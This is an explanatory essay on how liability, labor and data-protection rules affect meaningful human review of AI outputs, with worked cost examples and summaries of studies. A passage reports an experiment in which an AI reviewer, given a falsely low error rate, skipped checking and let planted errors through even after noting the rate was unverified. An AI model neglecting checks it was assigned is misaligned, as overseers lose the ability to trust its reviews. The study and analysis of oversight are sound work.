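# How liability and labor rules shape where human oversight survives in AI deployment

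## What counts as human oversight, and which rules put a price on it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and can notice its errors and correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers and companies rely on it wherever AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment. Because oversight costs money, a firm that uses AI decides, task by task, whether to pay somebody to check the output. The decision depends on what that person earns, how much the firm would owe if an error got through, and what legal benefits or obligations come with having a person present. Such rules can lead to checking that catches errors, but they can also lead to reviewers who do little more than sign off on the output.

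### One job application

A retailer uses software to score job applications, and a recruiter must approve each rejection letter before it goes out. The software gives one applicant 41 out of 100 and recommends rejection. In a meaningful review, the recruiter has the time, information, skill and authority to reach a different result, and sometimes does. The recruiter might open the file, notice that the software missed two years of relevant work under an unusual job title, and call the applicant in. A nominal sign-off is a human approval that meets a formal requirement but has almost no chance of changing the outcome, as when a recruiter has three hundred rejections to clear before lunch and approves them all. The retailer could also turn the approval step off and let the software send the letters itself. This applicant would almost certainly be rejected with either nominal sign-off or no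 approval step, although nominal sign-off would leave a recruiter's name on the file.

The company that built the scoring software is the developer, or "provider" in European Union law. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the software in its own work, and the recruiter is the reviewer.

In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Nominal sign-off is harder to count because it looks the same on paper as real review, but recruiters do describe it. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025. One senior recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move along the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved, and that she still felt in control because she was the responsible one. Another, who used an AI tool for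 the first screening, saw no need to double-check the candidates it had filtered out. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence that real review took place.

The experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* suggests how strongly AI recommendations can sway people's decisions. In each round, its 528 participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. They picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they worked alone or with an AI that favored neither group. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not human-resources professionals, as Surati and colleagues point out, and professionals might do better.

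The design also has a worse problem, which probably carries over to real hiring. The competing candidates had work histories that other raters had scored as about equally good, so no single pick was a mistake. The bias appears only across many picks, so a conscientious recruiter who looks at one batch at a time can't see it.

### Gates and switches

While the retailer's approval step is on, the recruiter is a human in the loop, because the AI's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. A human on the loop watches the AI act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the person does nothing, a gate blocks the output, while a switch lets it through. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become.

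One person can be both a gate and a switch. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (a gate) but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it (a switch). The same car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, so a person can only adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Oversight in hiring can also differ by decision. If software discards the weakest applications and a recruiter approves the rest, a human is in the loop for invitations but not for rejections, yet an employer could describe the whole process as having a human in the loop.

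A gate also takes paid time for every output, and work stops when no reviewer is there, so reviewers are always tempted to click faster. A switch takes paid hours of watching, but the work continues whether or not the watcher is attentive.

The usual view ranks these arrangements on one scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Baum and Laux object to the single scale because a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. Their definition requires an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who meets that definition from on the loop may protect people better than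 a bored approver in the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who reviewed AI conversations with students, adopts the same distinction.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. This seems to be mostly a choice of terminology, and they allow that a person in the loop may also oversee the system, though the two roles conflict somewhat. Under either definition, what matters for law and economics is that a person's presence is easy to verify but oversight is not, so a rule that rewards presence may produce presence without oversight.

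*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues told workshop participants that university rules required a human to check an AI's grading, then gave them 20 minutes to review two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A university that really worked to this timetable would have a human in the loop but would get very little oversight for its money.

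More time would help, but people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list it alongside anchoring, in which people who see the AI's answer before forming a view tend to end up agreeing with it, and "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts. The three also argue that long use of AI wears down the skills needed to check its output. The evidence for AI agents is still early, though the same worry about automation in general goes back to the 1980s.

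Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without any real ability to do so. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, liken the loose use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since the phrase suggests safety that the arrangement may not provide.

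### Who pays for an error

A firm's interest in real review depends heavily on what happens after an error gets through. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, mostly determines what happens then.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives one formula for how much care is enough, which compares the expected harm with the cost of preventing it, but notes that scholars dispute it. Suppose a pharmacy uses AI to write dosing instructions, and a pharmacist's check costs $3 and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10,000 injury. The expected harm is $10, so skipping the check is careless. If the check cost $15, skipping it would not be careless, and the injured patient would bear the loss. Under this formula, whether skipping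 the check is careless therefore depends partly on the pharmacist's wage.

Strict liability applies even without carelessness, so the pharmacy pays the $10,000 whether or not it checked, and whether or not a check was worth the money.

A reviewer's presence matters much more to a firm's defense under negligence than under strict liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that in a negligence case, human oversight mechanisms are concrete evidence of whether a developer met its duty of reasonable care. The same logic should help a deployer. A pharmacy with a pharmacist's initials on every label has evidence to show the court, even if the pharmacist spent only one second on each. Under strict liability, the initials are no defense, and the reviewer helps the firm only by catching errors. A court in a negligence case can still examine how the review was done. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes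 that in some cases the division of fault should depend on whether conditions allowed meaningful human judgment at all. But somebody has to prove what those conditions were, and the firm usually holds the records.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that American courts developed it in the mid-twentieth century because injured people had such trouble proving what a manufacturer had done wrong. Liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. For design defects, it has moved back toward negligence, and the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For warnings, it depends on whether the manufacturer gave an adequate one. Most AI errors look more like design defects than manufacturing defects, so product liability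 in the United States may be less strict for them than people often say.

Europe is about to test a broader version. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and the AI provider as its manufacturer, who can be liable without being at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's alert from less than four months before the deadline, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having completed the necessary national legislation. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or pure economic loss, so the retailer's rejected applicant has to rely on other law.

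All of these rules depend on the defendant being able to pay. A startup with $1 million in assets might deploy an AI that has a 1% yearly chance of doing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the startup can lose only its $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. Its liability share (the fraction of the harm that it expects to pay for) is therefore 2%. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Hiring an $80,000 reviewer who would prevent most of the harm would benefit society, but it would cost the startup far more than it saved in liability. Stricter liability doesn't fix this, because the startup still can't pay more than it has.

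### Four kinds of rule

The rules that bear on human oversight come from labor law, tort law, data protection and safety regulation, and lawyers seldom discuss them together. They are easier to compare by what they change for the firm:

1. The cost of the reviewer. A higher minimum wage raises the price of each hour of checking by low-paid staff.
2. The cost of an error. The EU directive makes the developer of a defective AI system pay for the injuries it causes, without proof of carelessness.
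3. The legal value of having a human present. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a firm that adds a person to the process may escape the restriction.
4. Outright requirements for people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

Some rules do two of these jobs. Negligence law puts a price on errors and also rewards a firm that can show it had a reviewer. The wording of a rule can matter as much as its kind. As Baum and Laux read the two EU articles, a perfunctory human check can satisfy the text of Article 22, while Article 14 requires someone with the preparation and capacity to intervene.

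A firm can also benefit from the presence of a human it doesn't employ. Workday, an American developer of human-resources software, faces a lawsuit from Derek Mobley, who alleges that its screening tools discriminated against older applicants. A federal court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". A spokesperson had already made the same point to the press, saying "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

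So the developer's defense rests partly on the deployers' recruiters. The defense is fair if those recruiters really do decide, but if they work like the ones who move candidates along almost blindly, the developer is taking credit for review that nobody performed. Legislatures have started to address who should pay. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to their relative fault.

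### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

A recruiter with a score and a résumé has a small, finished thing to check. Checking AI agents is different because these systems now do long tasks, taking many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must follow plans, tool choices and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Checking only the final output can miss a mistake made many steps earlier.

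*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that the output is right. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls more slowly because it consists mostly of paid human time. As the gap widens, firms can produce more and more work that they can't afford to check, and the paper predicts that many will deploy it unchecked rather than slow down. This prediction comes from a model, not measurements, and it would be less gloomy if AI reliably did much of the checking.

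Practitioners seem to expect human involvement to decrease in any case. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many anticipated a move to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The exception was a defense surveillance project, where a person stays in the loop whatever the technology can do because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

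## When does a human check pay for itself?

A human check pays for itself when it saves the firm more than the reviewer's time costs. For a single AI output, the net value of a review to the firm is:

(error rate × catch rate × liability share × harm) − (wage × review time) + signature benefit

The error rate is the fraction of the AI's outputs that are wrong, and the catch rate is the fraction of those errors that a given amount of review finds. Multiplying the two by the harm from an error gives the harm that the review prevents on average. Multiplying that by the liability share gives the part the firm would have paid for. The signature benefit is what the firm gains from a person's approval no matter how careful the review was, such as evidence for a negligence defense or a way around a restriction on fully automated decisions.

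### Pricing a six-minute check

Suppose a company uses AI to compile background reports on people applying to rent apartments. One report in 200 contains a serious mistake, such as somebody else's criminal record, and each mistake costs the applicant $2,000 in lost deposits, higher rent and wasted time. Few applicants sue, so the company expects to pay for only 25% of the harm. A clerk who compares a report with the court records takes six minutes and catches 70% of the mistakes, while one who only glances at the report takes ten seconds and catches 2%. These numbers are invented but plausible.

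An unchecked report does $10 of harm on average (0.5% of $2,000). Careful review prevents $7 of that harm, and the company would have paid a quarter of the $7, so the review saves it $1.75. At $15 an hour, six minutes of the clerk's time costs $1.50, so careful review is worth it. At $20 an hour, it costs $2.00, and the company does better with no review at all. Real employers can respond to higher wages in other ways, such as raising prices, so the switch is unlikely to be this clean in practice.

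Now suppose the law makes any human signature worth $0.50 per report to the company. At $20 an hour, careful review is then worth $0.25 more per report than no review, but a glance is worth $0.49 more than no review, so the company chooses the glance. A clerk signs every report, and nearly all the mistakes still reach landlords. If the company had to pay for all the harm, careful review would be worth $5.50 per report and the glance $0.64, so the company would go back to careful review.

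| Situation | Careful review | Glance | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour, pays 25% of harm | +$0.25 | +$0.01 | Careful review |
| $20 an hour, pays 25% of harm | −$0.25 | −$0.01 | No review |
| Same, plus $0.50 for any signature | +$0.25 | +$0.49 | Glance |
| Same, but pays 100% of harm | +$5.50 | +$0.64 | Careful review |
| Same, but error rate falls to 0.1% | −$0.10 | +$0.48 | Glance |

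In the last row, the AI is five times more reliable. Careful review now prevents $1.40 of harm but takes $2.00 of the clerk's time, so it is a net loss for society no matter who pays for the mistakes. The company still employs someone to glance and sign because it still gains $0.50 from the signature.

A company gets the $0.50 even if its clerk only glances at the records, so the money rewards only the clerk's presence. If it went only to companies whose clerks actually compared the records, careful review would be the best option at $20 an hour, even with a 25% liability share. But someone would then have to verify that the clerks had compared them.

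The formula also shows where a deployer's interests differ from society's. At $20 an hour, careful review is worth its cost to society whenever the AI's error rate is above about 0.14%, but it is worth buying for a deployer that pays for a quarter of the harm only when the rate is above 0.57%. Between those two rates, society would gain from a check that the deployer won't pay for, and an AI system that keeps improving will eventually pass through that range. Raising the deployer's share of liability narrows the range by lowering its upper limit. Shifting part of that liability to the developer widens it again, unless the two settle the matter by contract.

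The formula treats every report separately, but AI errors often come in batches. If a software update starts merging the records of people with the same name, a clerk who checks one report in fifty will probably notice fairly soon, and the fix will correct thousands of reports that the clerk never opened. Checking a sample can therefore be worth much more than the formula implies, even when checking every report is a waste.

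### How many minutes are enough?

The careful review and the glance are two points on a scale. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets the reviewer choose any number of minutes. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, with the same chance of success in each minute of looking. A caught error takes 10 minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later, so catching it saves 590 minutes.

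In the first minute of checking, the reviewer has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error if the draft has one. That minute is worth spending if the error rate times one-fifth times 590 minutes exceeds one minute, which requires an error rate above 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should check only if the error rate is above that threshold, and should stop once the chance of a missed error has fallen to 0.85%.

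Oddly, a sensible reviewer in this model lets through the same 0.85% of errors whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 2% of the time, but the effort drops from about 16 minutes per draft to about 4. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is so good that nobody should be checking it. This result depends on the assumption about how searching works, and when Lijo tried other search patterns, the rate of missed errors changed somewhat.

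Lijo's reviewer counts all 600 minutes lost to a missed error. A firm with a 25% liability share would act as if the loss were only 150 minutes. Its threshold would then be 5/140, or about 3.6%, so more than four times as many errors would get through, and an AI that was wrong 3% of the time would go unchecked.

All of this assumes that the firm knows the error rate, which it has to find out by checking. Lijo calculates that a firm would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The audits have to cover the kind of work the firm does, so a benchmark score can't replace them. A firm that changes its AI model every few months, as many now do, arguably has to start counting again each time.

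### The reviewer's own calculation

The company in the example paid a clerk for six minutes of careful review, but the clerk decides how to use that time and doesn't pay for the mistakes either.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice from the worker's side. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result, redoing the task by hand if the check turns up an error. The worker weighs a personal reward for success and a personal penalty for failure against the effort of working and checking. The employer usually has more at stake in the task's success and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, so the two can disagree about which option is best.

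Their illustrative numbers show how the worker and the employer can disagree. The worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker is so bad at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worthwhile, doing the task by hand raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 points to the worker. A worker who counts the effort of doing the task as a loss of 1.3 points does every task by hand. If the loss is 1.5 points, the worker gives every task to the AI and checks none of them. The employer then loses 2.6 points of expected success and gets back only 0.45, because it counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss.

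The gain from delegating is the same for each task, so a worker who benefits from delegating one task benefits from delegating them all. A small difference in ability can therefore switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why accountability can fail suddenly in workplaces that adopt AI. They also show that the shift is more gradual if delegating becomes more of a nuisance with each additional task, in which case some workers delegate only part of their work.

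Huang and colleagues also describe the move from checked to unchecked delegation as abrupt, but their assumptions make it gradual. Checking has diminishing returns in their model, so a worker who gets worse at spotting errors checks less and less, and has almost stopped by the time checking is no longer worthwhile. A sudden drop requires something extra, such as a fixed setup time, which real checking often has. If the clerk needs three minutes to log in to the court database before learning anything, a one-minute check is pointless, and a slight fall in the value of checking can cut the clerk's checking time from six minutes straight to zero.

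In this model, a better AI can make results worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and a worker loses 1.0 point per task to effort. Working by hand was worth 1.4 points and is now worth only 0.7, so the worker switches to unchecked delegation, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This worker judges the AI correctly and acts rationally, and one who overestimated the AI would switch even sooner. The damage disappears once the AI is at least as good as the person, which is already true of plenty of tasks in 2026, so the problem mostly affects work where AI is good but not yet as good as the people who use it.

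The evidence for the model is thin. Huang and colleagues fit it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as correct only if all 14 possible findings matched those of experts. The clinician alone was right in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help in 15. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI's help than without it. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on a difference of one case, and they offer it as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not as a test.

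Still, the model shows a weakness in the firm's calculation, which treated the catch rate as something the company could buy. If the company pays a clerk $1.50 for six minutes of review, and the clerk glances at the work for ten seconds and then looks at a phone, the company saves only $0.05. A company that expects this will stop paying for the review, even at a wage where a full six minutes of checking would have been worth the money.

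### Will checking become more expensive?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, the cost of verifying a task equals the expert's wage, times the delay before anyone can tell whether the work was good, divided by the expert's experience. The delay can be milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a startup. A firm verifies a task only if the cost is within its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on safety for that task. If a task is cheap to automate but verifying it would exceed the budget, firms use the AI without verifying its work. The paper calls this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

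Each firm in the model bears only a fraction of the harm from its unverified work, its liability share, so it sets a smaller verification budget than society would want. As that share approaches zero, so does the budget. Checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free, so even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused might check too little. The budget rises when liability rises and when the firm deploys more AI agents. It falls when the agents follow human intentions more reliably, just as a lower error rate made careful review less worthwhile for the background-report company.

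The paper also argues that the supply of good reviewers will shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it and firms are giving AI the routine work that used to train beginners. In the simplified version of the model, the stock of experience settles at the amount of practice people get divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half of the practice and nothing replaces it, the stock eventually halves and verifying a given task costs twice as much at the same wage. The clerk's check then takes twelve minutes instead of six and costs $4.00, so careful review is worthwhile for society only when the error rate is above 0.29%, up from 0.14%. Practice on simulated cases could make up the loss, but somebody would have to pay for it. Every correction an expert makes can also become training data for the AI that takes over the expert's work.

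Some evidence is consistent with this. The paper cites a 2025 estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% in relative terms. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. These figures describe a shortage of jobs for beginners, but whether there will also be a shortage of competent reviewers in ten years depends on how people learn in the meantime.

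Other assumptions are more doubtful. The model multiplies the wage by the whole delay before the truth comes out, as if the reviewer were paid for every day of waiting. An error in a background report might come to light after a year, but nobody pays the clerk for that year. The paper's justification is that the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome during that time. That responsibility is a real cost for an investment partner or the guarantor of a bridge, but much less of one for a reviewer who earns $20 an hour and won't be sued. The model therefore probably overstates how much slow feedback adds to the cost of checking ordinary office work.

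The model's definition of verification is also a problem. Once a machine can perform a check, such as testing whether a program works, the model classifies that check as execution instead of verification. Verification is then whatever machines can't yet check, so it's unsurprising that it stays scarce and human. The claim that verification is the bottleneck would be stronger if it covered all the checking that firms need, including the checks that software already does.

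### Can another AI do the checking?

Having a second AI check the first would cost a tiny fraction of the clerk's wage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that firms will do this and that it will give them false confidence, because two systems built in the same way will tend to miss the same errors. The paper's model represents this with a penalty that makes AI-checked systems drift away from human intentions much faster than human-checked ones, but the paper assumes the size of the penalty rather than measuring it.

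The value of a human check depends heavily on how many mistakes an AI checker has already caught. Suppose an AI checker reads the background reports for a cent each and catches 70% of the mistakes, cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.15%. If the clerk still catches 70% of what remains, a careful human check would prevent $2.10 of harm at a cost of $2.00. The clerk is then barely worth employing, because few mistakes remain. Now suppose the AI checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the first AI and catches only 10% of them. The error rate is still 0.45%, and the clerk would prevent $6.30 of harm. In both cases the company sees two AI systems that nearly always agree, and it can find out which case it's in only by having people audit a sample.

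Lijo ran a small experiment on how an AI reviewer decides how much to check. One Claude model drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. A stronger Claude model reviewed the drafts and could look up lines of the original statements one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

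When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. At 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upward it checked every line in all of them. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. This was slightly inefficient, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and checking one or two lines would sometimes have been better. The reviewer seems to have based its decision on whether a complete check would be worthwhile.

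Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. With the true rate, none did. Per draft, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, it wrote that the rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

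The experiment covers one model, with costs that Lijo wrote into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave. It also can't settle the argument about shared blind spots, because Lijo planted the errors and the drafting model made none of its own in 140 briefs. It does show that AI checking can also fail because the reviewer doesn't look. The reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed errors only when a flattering accuracy figure had led it not to look. In practice, that figure often comes from the developer, who is trying to sell the system.

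The reviewer could also check too much. In a separate comparison, the reviewer had no information about the error rate, checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and neither method left any errors.

### Code review without a mandate

Software is a useful baseline because few laws require a person to review ordinary commercial code. Firms that keep reviewers there do so mostly because they think the review is worth the money, and it often is. Suppose 5% of AI-written changes contain a bug that would cost the firm $2,000 after release, and a 20-minute review by an engineer who costs $90 an hour catches half of these bugs. On average, each review saves $50 and costs $30. The review pays for itself even though the engineer's wage is several times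 the clerk's, because the AI makes more mistakes here and the firm bears the whole cost of an outage in its own systems. The calculation changes for bugs that mainly hurt other people, such as a security flaw that exposes customers' data.

Firms did keep people involved in 2026, at least formally. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that AI agents now rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that developers still use manual checks to decide what reaches production. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Other firms may use AI for less of their code. In a survey cited in the same article, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted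 42% of their code in 2025. The survey was run by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools.

A figure for approved code doesn't separate careful reading from nominal sign-off. Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 are slightly more informative. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it, even though AI wrote most of the production code. But steering doesn't require review, so an engineer who described the task well and never read the result might well count toward the 88%. The other 12% may still have needed somebody's approval before release.

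*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence of real review. Chen and Stratton used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. But the number of finished pieces of work barely rose, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase above 12%. They trace part of the shortfall to code review, where reviews took longer, a larger share of the submitted code needed revisions, and reviewers left more comments.

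Reviewers who click "approve" without reading don't ask for more revisions, so at least some of the review in these firms was meaningful. It also seems to have become harder as the AI wrote more. Longer review times alone would be weaker evidence, since the code may have been waiting in a queue.

The result also counts against the prediction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will deploy unverified work rather than slow down to check it. These firms got far more code out of their agents and, on the whole, accepted the delay of reviewing it. They had a strong reason to, because a software firm has to fix the broken code it ships. The background-report company lacks that reason, since most of the harm from its mistakes falls on people who will never seek compensation from it. The data also end in March 2026, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. If their error rates have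 fallen far enough, some of the review that Chen and Stratton observed may no longer be worth its cost, and firms could reasonably drop it.

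## Do higher wages push human checks out?

In the background-report example, the company pays for careful review at $15 an hour and drops it at $20. If real firms behave the same way, raising the minimum wage from $15 to $20 would remove a check that protects rental applicants. No published study appears to measure how minimum wages affect human oversight of AI. Economists have studied whether higher minimum wages lead firms to buy robots, whether higher wages lead to more inventions that replace workers, and what happens to people in routine jobs. Most of this work suggests that firms automate more when low-paid labor becomes more expensive, but buying a robot is a different decision from no longer checking what a machine does.

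### Robots on both sides of a state border

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched records of American manufacturers' robot imports from 1992 to 2021 with census data. It counted a firm as a robot adopter once the firm started importing industrial robots. The sample covered about 240,000 single-site firms, according to Lichtenberg (*Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, 2026).

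States that raise their minimum wage differ from other states in many ways, so the preferred comparison uses firms in counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties have similar economies but different minimum wages. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. The effect is modest because few firms adopt robots at all. If 10 in every 1,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, an 8% increase would raise that number to 10.8.

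The border comparison may have a flaw. In *Re-Evaluating the Cross-Border Evidence on Minimum Wage Effects*, Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) examined a well-known study that used the same kind of comparison and found no link between minimum wages and restaurant employment. When they compared places within the same commuting zone instead of neighboring counties, the result reversed. They concluded that comparing neighboring counties in different commuting zones makes the employment effect look more favorable than it is. Nobody has shown that this bias affects the robot estimate, but it could. If counties with rising minimum wages were also growing faster for other reasons, their firms might have bought more robots anyway.

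The study covers factories, and its data end before generative AI spread. It doesn't measure what happened to jobs after factories adopted robots, or whether anyone monitored the robots. Robert Seamans, who co-wrote the study, cautions readers in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* not to treat it as a case against minimum wages.

Studies from other countries mostly find an effect in the same direction but suggest that it depends on the firm and the period. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* compares neighboring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. Minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007, but from 2008 to 2012 a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points. Robots may have become a better alternative to workers by then.

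Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) found no significant effect on robot adoption overall, but medium-sized and especially large firms became more likely to import robots if they had more minimum-wage workers. Small workshops can rarely use a robot enough to justify buying one. Only 716 of 465,587 Turkish manufacturers had ever imported a robot, but they included 258 of the 2,006 firms with at least 250 employees.

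Small firms could respond quite differently when deciding whether to keep a reviewer. Once a firm has AI software, it can often turn off an approval step for free, so the saving can be worthwhile even for a small one. The robot studies may therefore understate how readily small firms would drop human checks. But a firm that hasn't bought the AI yet might decide against a system that needs an expensive reviewer and keep doing the work by hand.

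### Patents, software budgets and routine jobs

Wages also seem to influence which machines companies invent. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) studied machinery patents from 3,236 firms between 1997 and 2011. They identified automation patents by technology categories where words such as "robot" were common. They estimated the wages each firm's customers paid based on the countries where the firm had patented before. When low-skill wages rose by 1%, automation patents rose by 2% to 5%, while other machinery patents by the same firms didn't respond. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount.

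This suggests that a wage increase in one country can affect oversight in others. If higher wages in California lead a developer to build a drive-through system that needs less supervision, restaurants in low-wage states can buy it too. Nain and Wang, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, similarly found that larger increases in American minimum wages between 1987 and 2017 led to more automation patents by firms in the same state. These were mostly small firms in manufacturing and in the information sector, which includes software companies.

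The closest evidence on buying software comes from Dai and Qiu's *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, which estimates that after a large state minimum wage increase, affected workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more per year on information technology for the first three years. Employment fell only slightly. An IT budget can pay for software that replaces a reviewer or for a dashboard that makes a reviewer more effective.

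*People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used American survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study how minimum wage increases affect workers in automatable jobs. It classified a job as automatable if it ranked in the top third for routine tasks. About 30% of the jobs held by people without education beyond high school met this definition. A 10% higher minimum wage reduced that share by 0.31 percentage points, roughly from 30% to 29.7%. The effect was larger in manufacturing, and too small to distinguish from zero in retail and finance. The paper also found some evidence of better opportunities for more skilled workers, possibly because someone has to maintain and troubleshoot the new machines. So a higher minimum wage could remove some routine jobs and create a smaller number of better-paid oversight jobs.

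Automation can also go along with higher employment at the firms that adopt it. Freeman (2020) reports that minimum wages led Chinese firms to buy more robots, that each robot replaced about 15 workers on average, and that firms with robots nevertheless employed more people. A firm that produces more cheaply can sell more and hire for the work robots can't do. Its competitors may lose jobs as a result, so growth at these firms doesn't mean employment grew overall.

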